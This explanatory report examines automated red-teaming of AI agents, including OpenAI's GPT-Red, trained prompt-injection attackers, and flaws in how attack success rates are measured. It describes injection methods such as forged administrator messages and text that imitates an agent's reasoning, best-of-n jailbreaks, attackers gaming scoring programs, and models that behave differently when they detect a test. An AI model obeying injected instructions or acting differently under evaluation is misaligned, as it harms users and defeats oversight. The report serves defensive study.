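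FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets the fastest schedule. A 20x provider in Class C must check the machine-based parts of its service at least every three days, and one in Class B at least every seven. Providers certified under the older Rev5 process in Classes C and D have a month. The rules also recommend, but do not require, that providers automatically look for weaknesses in samples of anything new or significantly changed. The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026) said in a June 2026 notice that it would revoke the certification of any service still not following them after 7 March 2027.

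An outside assessor examines the service once a year. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the assessor must establish whether the provider has done what it documented and whether the measures work, and cannot rely on documents and screenshots alone. If the provider says that a firewall blocks certain traffic, the assessor checks the firewall's settings and then checks whether the traffic is being blocked.

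Assessors of 20x services also examine the provider's automated checks. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, a set of pilot rules that the June rules replaced, told them to judge whether those checks were effective and complete and covered every listed part of the service. An auditor could review a red-teaming loop the same way, and could start by checking whether its attacker ever attacks through calendar invitations.

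Between the yearly assessments, the provider has to report important changes. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires 30 business days' notice before a "transformative" change, such as a new AI feature that uses federal customers' data in a different way. It also recommends an outside review beforehand if the decision needs human judgement. Adding a model to an approved AI service can count as "adaptive" if it doesn't expose customer data to new services. The provider must then tell customers within 10 business days after finishing the change. An agency could therefore use a new model for two weeks before hearing about it, whereas a certificate of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose could lapse on the first day.

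Customers get more than a certificate because providers must also produce quarterly reports on accepted vulnerabilities, major changes and reported incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The provider keeps the record of the assessor's findings, and the assessor must check that the provider hasn't changed the meaning of those findings. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, when FedRAMP itself certifies a service, the assessor no longer makes an overall recommendation, and FedRAMP makes the decision.

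The word "continuous" can be misleading. FedRAMP says its former "continuous monitoring" was in practice periodic scanning, which generally looked only for publicly catalogued software flaws. Even if such a scan ran every hour, it would not find flaws outside the catalogue. Outside assessment has problems too. ProPublica found that FedRAMP had authorised Microsoft's GCC High to handle sensitive government data despite years of concerns about its security, and that cloud companies hire and pay the assessors who review them. A spokesperson for the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the programme now has stronger oversight.

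FedRAMP is a better model for the timing of reviews than for their content. Its detection rules apply to cloud services in general and don't mention prompt injection, so an AI provider could check its servers every three days without ever testing its agent with the accountant's note.

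## How automated attackers are trained and kept varied

How much a daily test can find depends on the program that writes the attacks. A program that can invent new attacks costs much more than rerunning old ones, which is almost free. It also tends to repeat one successful trick unless its designers prevent that.

### From fixed lists to trained attackers

The simplest automated attacker works through a fixed list of prompts. It puts each one into an email or a web page, runs the agent and records what happens. This is good enough for regression tests, but developers can train their models on any list that has been public for a while. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues write in the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that fixed attacks no longer worked on leading models by mid-2025.

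A language model can write better attacks if it sees why its earlier ones failed. The tester prompts it to write an injection, shows it the agent's response and asks for a revision. If the office agent ignored a request for the customer file because the file had nothing to do with the invoice, the model can rewrite the request so that paying the invoice seems to require the file.

Structured search makes many such revisions and selects which ones to pursue. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker model writes several versions of each draft, a second model scores how close each came to succeeding, and the program drops the weakest. Genetic search keeps a varied collection of drafts and develops them over many generations. Either method can take hundreds of agent runs for a single task.

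The most expensive attackers are models trained by reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI used for its Atlas attacker. Training changes the model itself, so a trick that worked on one task becomes more likely on the next, whereas a prompted attacker usually starts each task from scratch. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compiled results for all four kinds of attacker on one benchmark, with OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano as the target. Fixed prompts succeeded in 0% of tasks, a prompted attacker that revised its drafts in 1%, and TAP in 8%. Two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith, succeeded in 96% and 100% with up to ten attempts per task, though a plainer version of the training reached only 24%.

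Search also costs money for every attack it finds, whereas a trained attacker costs a lot at the start but can then produce attacks in bulk. *SecPO* (2026), a study of how to harden models, reports that a successful search attack on one open model took an average of 109 queries and $5.92 before hardening, and 227 queries and $34.90 after it. At those prices, 7,000 successful attacks would cost about $41,000 before hardening and $244,000 after it. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore consider search suitable for testing a finished agent but impractical for producing the thousands of examples needed to train one.

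A prompted attacker can still be strong if it runs on a strong model. Kurakin and colleagues ran 16 attacking agents in eight teams, which shared notes, saw each other's best drafts and had 320 attempts between them. The agents had to make the target call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure when the user had asked it to book a tutor. Against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, attackers running on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never succeeded within 150 attempts. Attackers running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. Google had switched off the defences outside the model, so these figures don't describe its products. But they do suggest that an unchanged agent can become easier to attack when attackers get a better model. A provider should therefore repeat its search whenever a stronger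 attacker becomes available.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company keeps its attack model, GPT-Red, for internal use. The fullest account of the model's training is the accompanying technical paper, also titled *GPT-Red*, by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026). They started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

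OpenAI used self-play, in which the attacker and several defenders train at the same time by competing. Each round begins with a choice of environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and a defender. OpenAI adapted most environments from ordinary training tasks. One could resemble the office agent's task of summarizing a full inbox for a manager.

The training program then chooses an insertion point, usually the result of one tool call, and a goal such as sending a private file to an outside address. GPT-Red is typically given the user's latest message and the original text at the insertion point. It can change that text, or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's standing instructions to the agent.

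GPT-Red can practise on the defender before submitting an attack, much as the Atlas attacker did in its simulator, and only the final submission counts towards the reward. It gets a record of the defender's run and sometimes the probability of each token. It can also write short programs that test many variants at once. In a separate experiment, an attacker that revised its draft after each query succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

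Programs and language models then reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by being too long or not matching the format of the tool's output, and it earns no reward. Without this check, the attacker could earn rewards by changing things that no outsider controls. Attackers still found loopholes in the scoring. For example, when a defender's instructions banned unusual symbols, an attacker could get the scoring program to record a violation just by asking for an answer in Chinese.

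If the attack is valid, the defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender earns a reward only if it both resists the attack and finishes the user's task, because otherwise it could learn to stop reading mail altogether. Reinforcement learning then updates both models. In smaller test runs, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another.

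OpenAI needed many defenders because early runs with only one often produced an attacker that used a narrow range of attacks. One reliable trick is enough to earn rewards against a single defender, but when defenders have different weaknesses, the attacker earns more by finding out what works on each. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender.

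Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks mainly by reading them, and didn't count its methods. OpenAI credits an early version with finding a new class of attack, in which the injected text imitates the agent's own reasoning, but human participants in Gray Swan's 2025 competition used the same idea. Dziemian and colleagues found that it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies they identified.

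### GPT-Red against people and live agents

OpenAI ran an internal replica of that competition with GPT-5.1 as the target, using scenarios and goals that GPT-Red had not been trained on. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%.

Wallace and colleagues do not claim that the human attackers and GPT-Red had equal numbers of attempts or equal feedback. People in the original competition could see the agent's response and revise their attacks, but they chose which models and scenarios to attack. Gray Swan added GPT-5.1 only in the second wave, and it drew fewer attempts than the other models. GPT-Red had a specialised practice tool and was directly assigned to break this one model.

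The meaning of the 13% is also unclear. In the original competition, participants together broke even the most resistant model in 35% of scenarios, so 13% is probably not the share they broke as a group. It may be the average success rate of individual human attacks. If so, OpenAI compared GPT-Red's final attack, chosen after a period of practice, with a typical human attack rather than the best that 464 people could find.

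GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human testers when it could write only one attack, and much better once it could practise on the target. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of practice queries. Much of GPT-Red's lead over people may therefore come from practice, and the rest from training. Wallace and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-Red is better than human testers in general, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would not consider.

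OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on. Its goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine by forging details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live agent, but an outside criminal would first have to build the simulation. OpenAI reports no attempt by a person or another model on the same machine, so we can't tell how hard it was to break.

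In a third test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 attacked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. Both attackers used the same harness and the same ten data-theft tasks, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. They could attempt the tasks in any order and apply what they learned on one to the next. Over three runs each, they did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. This is the fairest of the three tests, since the main difference between them was the training. But ten tasks against one agent can't show how large GPT-Red's advantage would be on other tasks or against other agents.

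### More attacks, weaker defence

Providers can train their models on such attacks, as OpenAI does with those from GPT-Red. In November 2026, He and colleagues used RL-Hammer and PISmith to test whether attackers that succeed more often are more useful for this training.

The researchers ran both attackers on 560 tasks against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and kept every successful attack. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and supplied 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and supplied 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods not used in the training. These tests used 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging work. The most successful method against each copy hijacked the one trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks (19 of 40), and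 the one trained on RL-Hammer's in only 27.5% (11 of 40).

The other three comparisons, which used another model or another way of training the defender, were much closer. The larger collection did worse in two of them, by one task and by two tasks, and better by one task in the third. The large gap may also have a second cause. The copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks, against 60.8% for the other copy, and an agent that does less is harder to hijack. So the experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

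He and colleagues think the extra attacks mostly repeated a few methods. The designers of both attackers had tried to prevent this, but they had rewarded differences in wording rather than differences in method. PISmith's training encourages unpredictable word choice, and RL-Hammer's designers experimented with rewards for texts that differ from one another. RL-Hammer could earn those rewards by changing capital letters, rephrasing sentences or adding irrelevant text at the start, while still using the same method.

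If the office agent's attacker has learned that an urgent request from someone in authority works, it can reuse the tactic by changing only the details, replacing the accountant with a bank, noon with five o'clock and the customer file with the payroll. A program that compares words will rate these emails as quite different. A model trained on a thousand of them may learn to reject urgent requests from authority but still follow an injection disguised as an item on its own task list.

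PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built in response, rewards new methods instead. A language model first describes how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The program turns these descriptions into vectors, the columns of a matrix X, and looks for a small set of shared components, D, by minimising

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

Here Γ records how much of each component goes into each description. The first term is small when the components reproduce the descriptions well, and the second penalises descriptions that need many components. The result is a kind of dictionary of known methods. For each new attack, another language model gives a score E, from 0 to 1, for how fully the dictionary explains it. The attacker's additional reward is

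S × (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. A successful attack with an E of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with an E of 0.2 earns 0.8. Strange text that doesn't work earns nothing. The program rebuilds the dictionary at intervals but keeps the old entries, so the attacker gains little by going back to an earlier trick.

To check whether this helped, He and colleagues measured how well each attacker's dictionary explained a family of attacks that none of the attackers had seen. On Qwen3-4B, the average score was about 0.6 for PIPETTE and 0.2 for RL-Hammer. After the full PIPETTE training, adaptive attacks hijacked three models in at most 10% of AgentDojo tasks. However, PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns, so this result can't be attributed to greater variety alone.

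### Counting methods

PIPETTE builds its own dictionary as it runs, which makes it hard to compare with other attackers. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) instead uses a fixed list of 34 techniques, grouped into six classes and divided into 132 sub-techniques. It measures coverage as the share of the list that an attacker uses successfully at least once. Its attacker, also called AutoPI, has a language model write an injection for every sub-technique, then revises the failed injections using another model's diagnosis of what went wrong.

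Tests need to cover many techniques because an attacker needs only one that works. If a test leaves out the technique an agent is most vulnerable to, the agent will look stronger than it is. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to a single technique, faking turns of the conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too but evidently hadn't explored it fully.

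On AgentDojo, against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques, while the best of three rival attackers succeeded with 22. But with the same amount of computation, AutoPI succeeded on only 43% of the tasks, while a rival trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 84%. When AutoPI refined one strong opening attack instead of working through the list, it succeeded on 68% of the tasks but covered only 20 techniques. A provider might prefer working through the list to produce training material, and refining one attack to measure how often a determined attacker gets through.

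AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because the same list guides its search and scores the result. Damianakis and Psounis tried to correct for this by labelling every attack from its text alone and comparing equal samples of 98 successes. AutoPI's lead then shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the list, the runner-up, PIMiner, matched or beat AutoPI across all tasks, depending on the software used to compare the texts. AutoPI did lead on the tasks that the benchmark's standard attack had failed to break. Its attacks are probably more varied, but by less than the figures of 31 and 22 suggest.

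Wang and colleagues built PIMiner as a cheaper alternative to reinforcement learning. After each batch of tasks, a language model sorts the successes and failures into a library of strategies. For a new task, another model picks up to three relevant strategies, and the attacker then has about ten attempts. Against GPT-5.1, PIMiner succeeded in 62% of 21 scenarios from Gray Swan's competition. Kurakin and colleagues also found that keeping a record of what works helps an attacker. They tested their strongest attacker against Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with no stored strategies. It failed in 35% of scenarios when it couldn't save new strategies as it went, and in 5% when it could.

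Wang and colleagues estimate that the queries to target models during PIMiner's training cost about $20, compared with more than $100 for reinforcement learning. Their estimate excludes the attacker's own model, which they assume the user already pays for through a subscription. Damianakis and Psounis included the attacker's computing and found that PIMiner used the most computing of the four systems they compared. Each attempt took 14.5 seconds of graphics processor time, compared with 0.6 for AutoPI, largely because PIMiner's attacker writes about ten thousand tokens per attempt. PIMiner also relies heavily on two of its seven strategies, which supply about 80% of the examples it learns from.

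All these measures of variety concern how an attacker writes the injected text. AutoPI takes the place of the injection and the attacker's goal from the benchmark. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine dimensions along which prompt injections differ and finds that most of the nine benchmarks it examines cover only a small part of that range. An attacker that writes only emails could use all 34 techniques on the office agent without testing any injections through the calendar.

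## What an attack success rate shows and what it hides

Most comparisons of attackers and agents rest on one number, the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = successful attacks ÷ all attacks

An attack success rate depends on two choices. Testers decide what counts as one attack, and a judge, which may be a person, a program or a language model, decides which attacks succeeded.

### Attempts, scenarios and targets

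Suppose a red team tests three versions of the office agent, each built on a different model. It writes ten scenarios, such as a supplier's email or a shared document with hidden text, and tries each one 20 times on each version. Of the 600 attempts, 12 succeed. Nine are against the first version, in three scenarios. Two are against the second version, in two scenarios, and one is against the third.

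| Unit counted | Successes | Total | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 12 | 600 | 2% |
| Scenario on one version, broken at least once | 6 | 30 | 20% |
| Version broken at least once | 3 | 3 | 100% |

All three rates are correct, but the last two also depend on how many attempts the team makes. With 200 attempts per scenario instead of 20, attacks would probably succeed in more scenarios, even if the success rate per attempt stayed at 2%.

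Gray Swan's competition shows the same spread in real data. About 3% of attempts succeeded, but attackers succeeded in at least 35% of the scenarios on every model, and they broke every model at least once.

A low rate per attempt is less comforting when an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

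The 39% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The attacker could send 100 emails to the small firm, or one email to each of 100 firms that rent the same agent. An attacker who learns from failures should do better, and one who keeps sending an email that the agent always ignores will do worse.

### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares an ASR to the survival rate in a clinical trial. Doctors use that survival rate mainly to predict what will happen to other patients. Similarly, an ASR estimates how often attacks of a certain kind would succeed beyond the ones the team tried.

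What an attack success rate estimates depends on the threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues include in that model the success criterion, the attacker's resources and information, and a distribution of goals, meaning what attackers want and how often they want it. Testers also need a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single result.

We can conclude from two attack success rates that one system is safer than another only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each test is accurate. For example, Google's test of Gemini with teams of attacking agents counted an attack as a success when the model called a harmless, unrelated tool. Comparing that rate with the share of attacks that steal a file would make little sense.

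The researchers, all from Microsoft, found a mismatch of this kind in a well-known paper on jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Huang and colleagues (2023) tested two methods against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat and reported an 89% success rate for their own, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for a rival called GCG. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, and its rate was based on one response per request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. For each request, it collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring program chose the most promising one for the judge.

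With 392 responses, even a weak method will look strong. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses will succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing methods given different numbers of attempts is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with human testers may have a similar flaw.

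### The repeated-sampling experiment

To find out how much of the 89% came from the extra attempts rather than from changing the settings, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. They used the original 100 harmful requests and the same 49 settings, but drew 49 responses to each request under every setting.

The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests but rose slightly above zero for others, which is enough with 49 tries.

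Two requests can have an average attack success rate of 20% in different ways. If attacks on one succeed 40% of the time and attacks on the other never do, 49 tries at each will almost certainly break only the first. If attacks on each succeed 20% of the time, 49 tries at each will almost certainly break both. The share of requests broken doubles from 50% to 100%, although the average success rate per try is the same.

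Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether elaborate jailbreaks did better than repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods on 160 requests, with about 50 tries per request, but they tried each unmodified request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. They used a slightly different judge, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this model. Anyone who reports a best-of-50 result should therefore also report the success rate for 50 plain repetitions.

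The goals in a test can be misleading too. Chu and colleagues' 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that complying with only one would clearly violate it. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers such requests gets a high ASR even though it is only being helpful.

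### No successes, and one scenario that always fails

The auditors in the earlier example sent the office agent 300 attack emails, and none got a file out of the firm. Their ASR was zero, but the true rate could be higher. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 independent failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The result rules out rates above about 1% at the 95% confidence level, but it doesn't rule out a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 more emails would have the 39% chance of at least one success calculated above.

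Even the 1% limit depends on the 300 emails being independent and typical of what attackers will send. If the auditors wrote ten emails and reworded each one 30 times, they tested closer to ten ideas than 300.

An average can hide a serious weakness even in a large test. Suppose one agent resists every attack in 49 scenarios but always gives up the file in the fiftieth, when the instructions arrive in a calendar invitation. If the team makes the same number of attempts at each scenario, the ASR is 2%, the same as for an agent that fails 2% of the time in every scenario. But an attacker who discovers the invitation trick will get the file from the first agent on the first try, and would need about 50 tries on average against the second. Attackers choose the scenario, so the highest rate in any one scenario often matters more to the firm than the average. The team also needs the separate rates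 to know what to fix, because the first agent is weak in one scenario and the second is weak in all of them.

### When the judge is wrong

An ASR also includes the judge's mistakes. If α is the true success rate, then:

reported rate = (share of successes caught × α) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − α))

Suppose the true attack success rate is 0.5%, and the judge correctly flags 90% of successes but also wrongly flags 1% of failures. Of 10,000 attempts, 50 really succeed. The judge flags 45 of them, along with about 100 of the 9,950 failures. The reported rate is therefore about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the reported successes are false.

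A judge like this also makes improvement hard to see. If the provider retrains the agent and halves the true rate to 0.25%, the reported rate falls only to about 1.2%. It would still be 1% if no attack worked. A team that knows the judge's error rates can calculate the true rate from the reported one, but when attacks rarely succeed, a small mistake in those error rates can greatly distort the result. If the judge counts 1.2% of failed attacks as successes and the team believes it counts 1%, the team will calculate a true rate of 0.5% when it is really below 0.3%.

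This is a good reason to use a simple program as the judge where possible, since searching the office agent's outgoing mail for the unique code should almost never raise a false alarm.

A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores every system, because the judge may misclassify one system's answers more often. It can also be unfair when the judge is equally accurate on each system but makes different kinds of mistakes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates average 46% for one and 60% for the other.

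Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two systems. In a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), a rule-based judge gave a jailbreak a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to publish the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method.

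### Dreadnode's 85%

In May 2026, the security company Dreadnode described an AI agent that plans and runs attacks from plain-language instructions. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) reports that the agent carried out 674 attacks on Meta's model Llama Scout in about three hours, with a success rate of 85%.

The 85% success rate isn't defined, but it matches the platform's 573 recorded "findings" divided by the 674 attacks. The platform classed only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial ones, and the other 253 as refusals. The number of full and partial jailbreaks (421) equals the number of findings rated medium severity or higher, so the 152 low-severity findings appear to be refusals. Without them, the success rate would be about 62%.

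Each "attack" was also a search that averaged between 11 and 12 trials. Dheekonda and colleagues separately report rates of 96% for one of the three attack methods and 100% for the other two. Those rates can't average 85%, so they must measure something different from the 85% figure, perhaps the share of goals reached at least once.

The same language model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged them. A search that looks for high scores will also find responses that the judge scores too highly. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, and its errors were independent, a search of 11 trials would produce at least one false success about 10% of the time. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can overestimate severity, and their platform lets people correct the scores, but they give no error rate for Kimi K2 as a judge.

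The target and the tests were also narrow. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes Llama Scout as a mid-size, 17-billion-parameter model from April 2025, and points out that success against it is weak evidence about the strongest current models. Dheekonda told the site that he had not checked whether later versions of Scout resisted the same attacks. All 68 goals concerned harmful content or bias, such as getting the model to write a phishing email or a job advertisement in gendered language, whereas the harm in the office agent's case comes from sending a file.

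The individual findings are more useful than the rate. With one method, Scout wrote a complete password-stealing browser extension, although the attacker had not encoded the request or presented it as role-play. Anyone can see from that output that the weakness exists, whether the overall rate is 85% or 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exclude red-teaming used to show that a weakness exists from their criticism.

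### Testing without the product's safeguards

AI products usually have filters around the model, and testers often switch them off to study the model alone. The attack success rate they measure can be very different from the product's.

Depending on which version and safeguards are tested, a tester can report that harmful requests to a model nearly always work or that they never do. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the outer filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them all.

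The test with the safeguards on was closer to what a customer would experience, but on its own it would not have shown that the filters provided nearly all the protection. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version of the model that refused every request in the test. If the filters had been on throughout, OpenAI might have released the model without refusals as a second layer of defence.

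A test of a model without its safeguards may also measure what the model can do for an attacker. In a UK AI Security Institute test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the tested models lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. The result is strong evidence of hacking ability, but it doesn't show how often a criminal using the public version would get the same help.

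### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra", the earlier model (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

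GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. If it recognises tests more often, similar scores are weaker evidence that it behaves as well in ordinary use. But recognising tests evidently doesn't improve every score. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller model Sol were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, which led OpenAI to adjust when they refuse requests.

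Earlier experiments offer more direct evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research described removing the parts of a model's reasoning that showed awareness of a test. The model then behaved covertly more often.

Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model had remarked on being tested, or refused to continue, in about 13% of cases. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic's researchers found patterns of internal activity linked to fake or suspicious content and suppressed them. The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognizing tests explained only part of its good results.

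Counting the times a model mentions a test will miss some cases. OpenAI warns that a model's reasoning about how others will grade or monitor it may not stay visible in the text it writes before answering. In September 2026, the company added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Anthropic rewrote the scenarios in Petri, its automated tool for testing models' behaviour, to be more plausible, and added a program that checks for realism. Across ten models, each change reduced how often the models showed signs of recognising a test.

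These experiments were about models' own misconduct, so they don't show how much recognizing a test lowers the success rate of prompt injections. With injections, it is also harder to tell which kind of suspicion is a problem. If the office agent ignores the accountant's note because an urgent request for customer data looks like fraud, it will probably ignore a similar note at a real firm. If it ignores the note because the firm has only 12 emails and a customer called "Test Customer 3", its caution may disappear in a real inbox. Both refusals lower the ASR equally, but the provider could tell them apart by repeating the attack in a more realistic mailbox and seeing whether the rate goes up.

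## Whether provider-run testing has made agents more secure

Testing finds weaknesses in agents. GPT-Red, for example, got a live vending-machine agent to cancel a customer's order, and new safeguards were already in testing when OpenAI announced the result. It is harder to show that training on such attacks makes the next model more resistant, and harder still to show that fewer people lose money or data as a result. The best evidence from a provider concerns GPT-5.6, the first OpenAI model trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red.

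### Four success rates for one model

OpenAI attacked GPT-5.6 in several ways, with very different results:

| Attacks | Share that succeeded against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red, in the scenarios of Gray Swan's late-2025 competition | Under 4% |
| Strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the same competition | 0% |

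GPT-5.6 fails against one in 2,000 attacks or almost half of them, depending on the test. Much of the difference comes from how OpenAI chose the attacks.

In the direct tests, a user's message tries to override a rule set by the developer, such as never revealing a PIN. The 0.05% figure is for Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so this result mainly shows that it had learned to resist attacks from that system.

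In the replicated competition, OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on each of its models from GPT-5.3 onwards before attacking it. GPT-Red's success rate fell over successive releases. Wallace and colleagues switched off the defences outside the model, so they expect real attackers to succeed less often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives similar averages from OpenAI's indirect tests: 3.77% for Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% for the smaller models, Terra and Luna.

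Indirect attacks therefore worked on Sol about 75 times as often as direct ones. One likely reason is that an agent can't disregard the text that carries an indirect attack. The office agent has to read the supplier's email and use the facts in it while ignoring the instructions.

Wallace and colleagues deliberately made the held-out test hard. They ran each of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender, ranked the attacks by success rate, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each type of task, such as web search, and excluded software work with many tools from the injection training. Because the test uses the attacks that had succeeded most often, it will produce a higher success rate than a random sample would. Some recorded failures may also be due to grading errors or ambiguous tasks, which can stop any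 model from getting a perfect score.

The perfect result against human-written attacks is the least informative of the four. People wrote those attacks for earlier models and OpenAI reran them unchanged, so nobody could see how GPT-5.6 responded and try again. One attack appeared to succeed, but a person checked it and found that the judge had made a mistake.

The held-out results probably matter most to the small firm, because a criminal can use attacks that OpenAI never trained on. But the firm can't treat these results as the chance that a new attack will work, because of how OpenAI selected the attacks.

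### How much of the improvement comes from the training

Some of the gains between releases are large. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But the two models differ in many ways besides the training against GPT-Red, so this comparison can't show what caused the improvement.

A smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues comes closer. They trained a small GPT-5 model to resist direct injections from three kinds of attacker: a prompted model, a prompted model that could practise on the defender, and an attacker that kept learning during the training. With the learning attacker, the defender's resistance to attacks not used in training rose fairly steadily, and it rose faster and ended higher than with the other two. This is good evidence that training against better attackers makes a model more resistant, but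 it covers only direct injections, and the small firm has more to fear from indirect ones.

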